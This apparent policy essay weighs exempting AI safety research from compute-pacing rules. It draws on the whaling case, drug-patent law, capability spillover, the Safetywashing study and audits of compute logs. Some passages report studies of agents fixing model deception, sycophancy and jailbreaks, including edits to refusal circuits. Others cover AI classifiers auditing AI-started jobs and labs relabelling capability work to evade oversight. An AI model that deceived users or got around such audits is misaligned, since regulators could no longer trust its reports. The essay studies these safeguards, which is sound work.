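Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1986 and began a research program in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years, the program killed more than 6,700 minke whales. In 2005, Japan replaced it with a larger one, JARPA II, which also had targets for fin and humpback whales. Australia brought a case in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled on the case in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014).

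The court declined to define scientific research and rejected a four-part definition that Australia proposed. It accepted that the program broadly involved research, then considered whether, in using lethal methods, the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan's own opinion could not settle the matter. The court did not have to decide how valuable the research was or what motivated individual officials. Officials could have motives other than research, but the research objectives alone had to justify the program as Japan designed and ran it.

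The evidence on sample sizes weakened Japan's case most. JARPA II's annual target for minke whales was about double that of the earlier program's last years, though the two programs had much the same subjects, objectives and methods. Japan had launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished its final review of the earlier program. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information the research needed. The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods, such as biopsies or satellite tags, could replace some of the killing.

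Actual catches fell far short of the targets in all but one season.

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | 850 | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whales | 50 | 18 over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 | None |

Japan did not revise its objectives or targets, and it maintained that it could get meaningful results from a much smaller catch. The court took this as a sign that the targets were larger than the research reasonably required. The program also had no end date. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the program's objectives.

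Japan sold the whale meat, which the convention allows. The court held that selling meat and using the proceeds to fund research did not by itself forfeit the exemption. But a government could not raise money for the research by killing more whales than its research objectives reasonably required. The evidence suggested that funding considerations had influenced the design of JARPA II.

The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and it ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for that program. A commentary from Lancaster University (2014) noted that the court avoided describing the program as commercial whaling. The court did not need to call it that, because the bans covered any whaling that failed the research test, except subsistence whaling by aboriginal communities. The court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its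 duty to submit the program for review, even though its permits failed the research test. Similarly, a lab that files complete paperwork may still be using far more compute than its research needs.

The court took nearly four years to decide the case, and by then JARPA II had been running for more than eight. Japan began a new research program in 2015 and left the convention in 2019.

### Drug research and commercial benefit

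U.S. patent law contains a more generous exemption. Using a patented invention without permission normally infringes the patent, but 35 U.S.C. § 271(e)(1), enacted in 1984, allows it "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" under federal drug laws. Companies can therefore prepare an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while someone else's patent is still in force.

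The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the exemption broadly in *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd.* (2005). Merck KGaA, a German drug company, had funded experiments on compounds that stop new blood vessels from growing, which could help treat cancer. Integra and a research institute owned patents covering the compounds, and a jury awarded them $15 million. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back to the lower court, holding that the exemption can protect experiments that fail or whose results never reach the FDA. To qualify, a company needs a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may work and that the experiments will produce information relevant to an FDA application. Basic research on a compound, with no particular drug in mind and no reasonable belief that the compound will have the intended effect, is not exempt.

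An exempt activity can also help a company commercially. In *Edwards Lifesciences v. Meril Life Sciences* (2024), Meril had brought two artificial heart valves to a medical conference in San Francisco while looking for doctors to run clinical trials. The valves never left their bag, but Edwards, a competitor, argued that Meril had imported them as sales tools. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that the import was reasonably related to seeking FDA approval, so Meril's underlying purposes were irrelevant. It relied on an earlier ruling that protected a company's tests of a medical device even though the company allegedly ran them to attract customers and a buyer for its rights.

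Under this interpretation, "solely" means that each use must be reasonably related to FDA approval but may also serve other purposes. A dissenting judge thought the word should limit the exemption to uses meant only to develop information for the FDA, according to *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Scope of Safe Harbor Defense to Patent Infringement*, an account by Fenwick, the law firm that represented Meril. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in August 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear it the following January, as Kass (2025) reported in *Supreme Court Turns Away IP Safe Harbor Dispute*.

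The exemption still has limits, because courts judge each activity separately. In another case the Federal Circuit cited, a company made 21 batches of a drug before it had permission to sell it, and a jury found that only seven qualified for the exemption. The company had made some batches to prepare for an FDA inspection and others for commercial testing. The court has also refused to protect routine record-keeping for drugs already in commercial production. Monitoring a deployed AI model is similar because it is a normal part of selling the product safely.

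### What carries over to AI

The whaling test would work well for checking whether a project's compute fits its stated aim. Suppose a lab wants an exemption for 25 units of compute to study whether its models conceal what they know. An auditor could ask how the lab arrived at 25, whether a smaller model would do, and what the lab would learn if it stopped halfway. If a pilot study showed that 4 units were enough and the lab used 25 anyway, the research would not justify the other 21. The auditor would only need to show that the lab could not explain the amount, not that anyone lied or that the extra work was capability research.

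The two bodies of law also suggest that a lab should not lose its exemption just because a safety project improves a product, but that it should not be able to cite that improvement to justify using more exempt compute. The whaling court held Japan's meager research output against it, while the Supreme Court left room for experiments that fail. A regulator can follow both by accepting individual failures but becoming suspicious when a large program produces no useful results for years.

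The FDA specifies what a drug application must contain, so a court can ask whether an experiment might contribute to one. AI labs have no equivalent standard, but a regulator could create one by specifying what a lab must show about a model's safety before training or releasing a stronger model. It could then exempt work that could reasonably help to show this. The exemption would exclude basic research that doesn't address a particular safety question, some of which may matter a great deal in the long run. A small separate allowance would cover some of that research.

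Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how many whales a study needs, but they have no accepted way to calculate how much compute a study of deception needs. When they are testing whether a behavior appears only in very large models, the scale of the experiment is part of the research. Regulators would also need to decide much faster than the whaling court did. Reviewing each large project beforehand, within a few days, would be more useful than a judgment years later.

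The biggest difference is in the side effects. When drug research helps a company compete, the patent holder may lose money, but earlier competition is one of the benefits the law was meant to allow. Safety research that advances AI capability speeds up the progress a pacing rule is supposed to slow. Limiting the scale of exempt research would not reliably prevent this. A whaling program that kills a tenth as many whales has about a tenth as much meat to sell, but a small safety experiment could reveal a training method that speeds up all of the lab's later large runs. Such an experiment would easily pass the whaling test because its compute would be reasonable for its stated aim.

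## How exempt safety work can advance capability

Capability spillover is capability progress that results from real safety research. It differs from relabelling because the lab breaks no rule and may not have wanted the progress. A lab can reuse a safety method in its products, train on data that safety researchers collected, or design new models using what they learned. Safety and capability research may also share staff and computing systems, or the same AI agents may do both. Most of these routes have been documented, but nobody has measured how much capability progress a unit of safety compute usually produces.

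### Reusing safety methods

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of safety work advancing capability. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior and asked which was better. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward for training the system. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

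OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, this training took less than 2 percent as much compute as training GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method.

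The method therefore made models far more useful to customers with little extra compute. Whether it made them more capable depends on the measure. The new models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary training text to recover most of the lost performance.

It is also unclear how much safety researchers sped up this progress. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would increasingly have developed human feedback training on their own. If he is right, the spillover from safety research consists only of getting this progress sooner.

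### Better training signals and data

Some safety researchers study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. One approach is to check each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to math problems, then trained a model to spot bad steps. When this model was used to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each test problem, 78 percent of its picks were correct, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final answers.

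OpenAI presented step-by-step feedback as good for safety because it rewards reasoning that people can follow, but it also makes a system better at math. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safetywashing* that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback and better math performance, without a particular safety problem in mind.

Data also remains useful after the computation that produced it ends. A lab could create a set of labels during an exempt project and reuse it in every later training run. A regulator who counts chip-hours would count the project's compute once and miss the benefit to later runs.

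### Understanding that guides model design

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small circuits inside language models that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. They argued that these circuits explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The work was interpretability research, which Anthropic does mainly for safety.

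Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the idea to design a new kind of model based on state space models, which need less compute than the transformer, the design behind most language models. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they tested state space models on small recall tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that they struggled to recall earlier words and compare them with later ones. The team then built a layer that could do both. A small model that combined this layer with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text better than a transformer of the same size.

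In this case, researchers outside the company that did the safety work benefited. The AI Futures Project's plan would make labs publish their exempt research. A lab has less reason to slip capability work into an exempt project if its competitors can read the results. But publication also lets every lab benefit when real safety research advances capability. If a rule is meant to slow the whole industry, sharing such an insight with every lab undermines the rule more than keeping it within one lab would.

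### Shared staff and computing systems

People carry what they learn from one project to the next, and a regulator cannot measure that learning by counting chips. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei both co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback. Three years later, Brown was first author and Amodei last author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Authorship alone does not show which skills they carried over.

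Computing systems for safety and capability work are also hard to separate. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its shared pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to a passage Gan quotes. Its 6 percent figure for safety's share of research compute relied on best-effort labels. If a safety team at such a lab wrote software that ran experiments faster or recovered more quickly from chip failures, every other team could use it too, even if all of the safety team's own experiments were plainly about safety.

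### AI agents that can serve both aims

AI research agents can combine several of these routes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could fix ten known problems in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful).

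For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their scores and code on a forum and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

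The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers had proposed fixes for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

Most of the methods were ordinary ways of adjusting a model after its initial training. Ninety-eight percent of the proposals against sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers. Ninety-five percent of those against power seeking used preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Companies use this method, which is closely related to training from human feedback, to improve chatbots. The methods against jailbreaks were more specific to safety because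 they combined safety training with edits to the part of a model's internal activity that controls refusals.

One agent working on sycophancy added an entry to the shared survey on how to change one behavior without making the model forget others. The agent recommended the technique as a way to "buy back capability margin" with few resources. Product teams face the same problem whenever they fine-tune a model for a new task, so they could use the entry as it stands.

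The study does not show how much capability progress this work produced. Chen and colleagues tested each model on college-level knowledge, math and instruction following, but only to reject methods that seriously damaged the model. Among the ten methods they reported, knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight and math scores for seven, while instruction-following scores fell for all ten. The samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 points could go undetected. These scores do not suggest that the repaired models became much more capable. But if a lab reused the methods, the gains would appear in later models, which the study did not cover.

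The system for organizing the agents may be more useful to capability researchers than any method the agents found. In single trials on sycophancy, removing the forum cut the agents' score from 23.3 percent to 17.1 percent, and removing the survey cut it from 29.4 percent to 20.7 percent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. These findings are not specific to safety. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a lab could replace the safety tests with coding tests and keep everything else. The system might work even better for capability research, where Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get.

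Agents also weaken one limit on exempt research, the supply of safety researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A lab with a large allowance of exempt compute might therefore be able to use all of it with a small staff, at least on problems it can score automatically.

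Some safety training may also come to need much less compute. In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix the same ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, close to the 72 percent scored by the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The result covers only these ten known problems, not safety in general. If it holds up, a lab with a fixed allowance of exempt compute would have more left over and more reason to look for other work that might qualify.

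### What the Safetywashing study measured

The main attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capability is a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They took 26 chat models, now dated, and combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into a single score. This score is the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in their results.

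They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each of several safety tests, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. They repeated the comparison using training compute instead of the score for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

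| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used to study oversight) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
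| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (used to study oversight) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
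| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, several of the safety tests effectively measure capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely track capability.

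Whether a safety test also rewards capability can depend on how it is scored. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy on a knowledge test, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. The second term approaches zero as a model gets nearly everything right. A lab could therefore improve its Brier score by training a more accurate model, even if the model's calibration did not improve.

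Test designers can avoid some of this overlap. MASK, a 2025 honesty test with the same first author, first measures what a model believes, then whether it contradicts those beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Chen and colleagues used MASK as one of their tests for deception.

### Why correlation does not measure spillover

The 2024 study compared finished models, and training compute affects both their safety scores and their capability scores. Suppose a lab trains two models without doing any safety research, and uses ten times as much compute for the second. The second will probably do better on both TruthfulQA and a general knowledge test. Safety and capability scores would then be perfectly correlated across the two models, although safety research contributed to neither.

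The MT-Bench results suggest that something like this happened. Among base models, which have not been trained to act as chatbots, MT-Bench scores still had a 64.2 percent correlation with capability. Some of the best base models beat many chat models, so a lab could evidently do well on this "alignment" test without alignment training.

A high correlation is therefore better evidence that labs could relabel capability work as safety research than that safety research spills over into capability. A lab could train a larger model, report that it was more truthful and claim the compute as safety research. A low correlation does not rule out spillover, so it does not show that research is safe to exempt. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test, but the agents fixed sycophancy with a training method that a lab could use for many other behaviors.

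To measure the spillover from a safety project to capability, researchers would have to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the project's results and once without them, and compare the two versions' capability. They would also have to work out how much capability research it would have taken to produce the same gain.

### The arithmetic of spillover

The spillover rate, b, is the capability research compute that would yield the same capability progress as one unit of safety compute. Let C be the compute that a rule allows for capability research, s the exempt compute and m the fraction of exempt compute that the lab relabels. The relabelled part, ms, counts in full as capability research. The honest part, (1 − m)s, counts at the rate b. The lab's effective capability compute is then:

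C + [m + b(1 − m)]s

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leave 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so b is 0.2 (5 divided by 25) and the lab's effective capability compute doubles from 5 points to 10. If the lab also relabels a tenth of its safety compute, the relabelled part adds 2.5 points and the rest adds 4.5, which brings the total to 12 with the original 5.

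If the pace of progress rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, increasing compute from 5 points to 10 raises the pace by about 41 percent, and increasing it to 12 raises the pace by about 55 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured b. Gan also uses 0.2 in the cases with spillover, but that is another assumption.

The same spillover rate matters far more under a strict rule than without one. At a rate of 0.2, a lab with 50 units of compute in capability research and 5 in safety research gains 1 effective unit of capability compute, which speeds it up by about 1 percent. The proposed rule cuts the lab's capability research to 5 units and raises its safety research to 25. Spillover then adds 5 effective units, which is half of the lab's effective capability compute.

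A single rate also hides large differences between projects. Human feedback training used little compute but improved answers, as judged by people's preferences, more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. That implies a rate far above 1, but the rate was negative on the language tests where scores fell. Most safety projects may add nothing to capability, while one in a hundred changes how the whole industry trains its models. An auditor who examined a typical month of exempt work could easily miss that project.

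### When spillover is acceptable

Supporters of an exemption can reply that some spillover is acceptable if the work improves safety more than capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for work that improves safety disproportionately. By this standard, a regulator should not reject a project just because it also advances capability.

The table illustrates the trade by applying Gan's formulas to allocations that Gan does not work through. It assumes a spillover rate of 0.2 and, as before, measures safety knowledge in months of learning at the ordinary 5 percent share.

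| Share of compute | Months from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts | Safety knowledge gained, in months' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed: 50% capability, 5% safety | 18 | 18 |
| 5% capability, 5% safety | 32 | 32 |
| 5% capability, 25% safety | 28 | 46 |
| The same, with a tenth of the safety share relabelled | 27 | 42 |
| The same, with all of the safety share relabelled | 21 | 11 |

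Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent shortens the slowdown by almost four months, but the lab still learns much more about safety. This would be true even if b were 1, meaning that safety research advanced capability as fast as capability research does. It would then gain 35 months' worth of knowledge with the larger safety share and 29 with the smaller one. Relabelling is much more damaging because it both speeds up capability and takes compute away from safety. A lab that relabelled everything would learn less about safety than it would have at full speed.

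A comparison by Gan supports the same conclusion. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, taking compute from customers to raise the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers that chance to 58.1 percent without spillover and 58.7 percent with a spillover rate of 0.2. The rule in this comparison leaves capability research at 50 percent, where spillover has little effect. The risk figures are judgments, not estimates from data. Not knowing the spillover rate in advance also makes it harder to choose the right rule.

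The reply depends on how much safety knowledge the extra compute produces. In the table, the larger safety share has to raise the monthly rate of learning by about 13 percent to make up for the lost time. Gan's assumptions imply a rise of 62 percent, which leaves plenty of room for error. But if safety research were short of good ideas rather than compute, the rise could fall below 13 percent, and the lab would know less about safety than it would without the exemption. Counting only safety knowledge also omits the value of the lost months to governments, which need time to respond to stronger AI.

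To show that spillover is worth accepting, a regulator would need to measure both the safety benefits and the capability gains from exempt work. Measuring the capability gains means running the paired training experiments on a sample of exempt projects and tracking whether later models use the results. The tests would have to be much more precise than those in the agent study. Detecting a change of 1 point instead of 11 takes roughly 120 times as many randomly sampled questions. The agent study used 300 questions from its knowledge test, and 120 times that number would be about 36,000, more than the 14,042 the test contains.

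Safety benefits are harder to measure. Gan argues for measuring how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk of catastrophe, rather than how many papers or test results it produces. Tests for known problems can partly replace this assessment, but Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no tests.

Both measurements also need a comparison with what would have happened without the exemption. If a lab would have done the same safety research anyway, the exemption did not produce the knowledge. If product teams would have found the same training method a month later, the spillover advanced capability by only a month. A regulator would also need to estimate how much exempt compute the lab relabels, which requires access to the lab's records because paired experiments cannot reveal it.

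## Checking how exempt compute is used

An auditor who suspects a lab of relabelling capability work as safety research has to start with the lab's own records of computing jobs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, publish the totals about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify them. The proposal shows which records an exemption would need and where those records could be wrong.

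### One job from scheduling to audit

Suppose a researcher on a lab's safety team wants to fine-tune a model to admit more often that it doesn't know an answer. She asks for 64 chips for 50 hours, or 3,200 chip-hours, and the lab's scheduling software starts the job when enough chips are free.

The software then creates a log entry. For a research job, Dean and Larsen would record the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would also link to that agent and to any further jobs that this job started. These fields don't include the job's purpose, which the company infers later, when AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether the job counts as capability work.

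Before adding up the jobs, the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. The conversion can change the result a lot. If a lab's safety team uses 10 of every 100 chip-hours, but on old chips a third as fast as the rest of the lab's, its share drops from 10 percent in raw hours to 3.6 percent after conversion.

The published report would include the totals, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The company would draw these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If the lab had relabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would contain at least one relabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If it had relabelled only 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent in one report but 98 percent over half a year of reports. These odds assume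 that the auditor recognizes every relabelled project in the sample. An auditor who recognized only half of them would catch a lab that relabelled a tenth of the compute 79 percent of the time in any one report.

| Stage | Who supplies the information | How the record can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the job | The researcher or an AI agent | It names the wrong project or dataset |
| Logging | The company's software | It misses jobs on chips outside the company |
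| Converting chip-hours | The company's staff | The conversion ratio undercounts some chips |
| Classifying the job | AI classifiers and reviewers | They count a capability job as safety research |
| After the job ends | Often nobody | The lab later builds the result into a product |

Some of these errors can happen without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about work on outside compute and about misclassified capability research, and would require companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. They don't expect their basic method to work against a company determined to get around a slowdown, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures.

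If the 6 percent error is a share of all compute, it is a serious problem for an exemption. In Larsen and Dean's (2026) example of a lab today, research with little effect on capability takes only 4 percent of compute. The blog version of their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also shows the same lab after a large shift away from capability research. The figure is then 11 percent, and an error of 6 points would still be more than half of it.

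AI agents make checking harder by increasing the number of jobs. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If each started one job a day, the company would have 30,000 new jobs to classify daily. People could check only a small sample, so AI classifiers would have to handle the rest. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Giving every job the label of the agent that started it would be simpler, but one wrong agent label would then spread to hundreds of training runs.

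### Why training is easier to recognize than capability research

Training and inference put different loads on the hardware. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for days or weeks. The chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and the run periodically saves a complete copy of it. Inference consists of many short requests that small groups of chips can process separately, and the load rises and falls with customers' working hours. A cloud provider that rents chips to the lab can observe these patterns without reading the lab's files. Heim and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, found that providers can tell whether a customer is running training or inference.

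Labs also bill customers for external inference. If a lab claims that 45 percent of its compute served customers, an auditor can compare the claim with what the lab billed them for.

The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the run generating attempts, which is inference, before the results change its weights. A lab could also have an outside company generate training data with the lab's model and send it back, and the computing would look like ordinary customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen would log whether each customer's request feeds into training and report that compute separately. But under some customers' contracts, the lab keeps no copy of their prompts, so an auditor would have no transcript to check.

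None of this helps much with safety research. The fine-tuning job in the example could use the same chips and code as a job that teaches the model to fill in spreadsheets. Only the data would differ, and even the data may not show whether the job is safety research, since customers also prefer a model that admits ignorance to one that invents answers. To classify the job, an auditor has to understand the experiment and learn what the lab plans to do with the result, which a cloud provider can't do from outside.

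Some chips can use cryptography to prove what they ran without revealing the details, and the AI Futures Project suggests funding more tools of this type. These tools would make logs harder to fake, but even a perfect record of which program ran on which data doesn't show whether the work was safety research.

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban had a similar problem in 1963, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year avoided the need for these inspections by leaving out underground tests. A stopgap pause with no safety exemption also avoids intrusive inspection, but it does so by prohibiting the ambiguous work as well.

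### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety during one week in July. Soni reported that the safety share was 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself.

Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Under that convention, a job that helped safety somewhat more than capability could presumably count entirely as safety research. Dean and Larsen use a much stricter definition, under which any positive effect on capability makes a job capability work, even if it also helps safety. A lab that switched from Anthropic's convention to theirs could report a lower safety share for the same experiments.

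The stricter definition tests the effects of each job, and it would deny the exemption to a good deal of real safety research. Training from human feedback would fail the test, and so would step-by-step feedback on math problems. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They mainly want to stop a lab from making large capability gains with compute that it reports as something else.

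Counting compute used to serve customers lowers safety's share to roughly 4 percent, so Anthropic would meet a 5 percent floor on research compute but miss a 5 percent floor on all compute. A lab that knew in advance which week counted could also raise its measured share by saving its safety experiments for that week.

Anthropic's financial accounts can't replace these labels, because the company assesses its shared pool of compute as a whole, not by workload. Gan notes that the registration statement the company filed before selling shares to the public gives an upper limit on compute spending for paying customers, but combines research, internal use and free users in the remainder. A regulator could use that remainder as a rough check on how much compute goes to research, but not on how much goes to safety. The accounts also measure dollars, which may not match chip-hours if one team uses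 more expensive chips than another.

Even accurate compute figures would be a poor measure of a lab's effort on safety. According to Business Today, Anthropic pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, and that labs have no standard method for measuring any of this.

Outsiders know even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and for inference. These estimates could expose a lab that left a large block of chips out of its report, but they don't separate safety research from capability research. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tried to measure that division from publications. It had an AI model judge whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety, based only on their titles. This method gives a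 small experiment the same weight as one that used thousands of chips, and it misses unpublished work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The size of a compute commitment depends on the total it is a share of and the period it covers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on alignment over four years, but many readers took this to mean a fifth of all the company's compute.

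Suppose a company makes the same pledge with 100 chips, then runs 100 in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Over the four years it uses 1,500 chip-years of compute.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of whatever the company runs each year | 300 chip-years | 20% |
| 20 chips running for all four years | 80 chip-years | 5.3% |
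| 20 chip-years in total, or 5 chips a year | 20 chip-years | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, but OpenAI never explained which of the others it meant. The pledge also had no yearly minimum, so the company could have left most of the work until the fourth year without breaking the pledge.

OpenAI announced the pledge along with a new alignment team. It disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Outsiders could not check this against the company's records, because OpenAI had not said how much compute the 20 percent represented.

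A regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring each lab to devote a share of the compute it actually uses each quarter to safety research. The required amount would then grow as the lab used more compute, and the lab could not put off the research for years.

### Relabelling in Chinese tax returns

Nobody has measured how much compute labs would relabel under a pacing rule, but economists have measured how companies responded to a tax break for research. In China, companies that qualify as high-tech pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25. From 2008, a company had to spend at least 3 percent of its sales on research and development to qualify if its sales were large, 4 percent if they were medium, and 6 percent if they were small.

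*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) uses tax records to study tax cuts for companies that report a minimum amount of research. Many companies reported just enough to qualify. Chinese companies record research as an administrative expense, so the economists also examined other administrative spending. Just above the minimum, reported research jumped while other administrative spending fell, which suggests that some companies had relabelled ordinary overhead as research. Using a model, the economists estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled.

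Relabelling at the same rate would considerably weaken a pacing rule. If a lab used 24.2 percent of a 25-unit safety floor for capability research labelled as safety work, that would be about 6 units, more than the 5 units that the AI Futures Project's proposed split openly allows for capability research. The true rate could be higher, because a lab under a binding cap has a stronger motive to relabel than a company that wants to pay less tax, or lower, because an auditor working inside the lab would see far more than a tax office does.

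The method may be more useful than the number because the economists did not have to decide whether any particular project was research. An auditor could compare a lab's compute use across all categories before and after an exemption starts. If safety research rose by 20 units in the month that product research fell by 20, and the same people kept running the same code, the lab probably just relabeled the work. But the economists had many companies to compare, and a regulator would have only a handful of labs, so the auditor would have to confirm a suspicious shift by examining individual jobs.

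The study's results also support an exemption with a required minimum over an open-ended one. In the economists' simulations, where relabelling was common, tax cuts that depended on reaching a minimum level of spending worked better than credits for each unit of spending.

### Publication in place of classification

The AI Futures Project would avoid the boundary problem by making labs publish everything they do with the compute in the safety floor. If a lab uses this compute to develop a better training method, it pays for the compute and its competitors get the method for free. A lab seeking an advantage would do better to develop the method on its ordinary research compute, where it can keep the work secret. The regulator then doesn't need to classify each project, and an auditor only has to check that the published code and results match the jobs in the log.

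This argument is weaker for a floor than for an exemption. Under an exemption, the lab can sell the compute to customers instead, so publishing a capability result means giving up revenue. Under a floor, the lab has to spend the compute on published work anyway. If it chooses capability research, it gives up only the safety research it would otherwise have done, which may have no commercial value to it. It can't keep the method secret, but it gets a better model, and competitors with fewer chips may be unable to use a method that works only at large scale.

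Publication also covers only the compute that a lab declares, so a lab could publish all its work under the safety floor and still do capability research on chips it never reports. Even a publication rule therefore needs a reliable count of all the lab's compute. Larsen and Dean propose disclosures partly to prevent this kind of unreported research.

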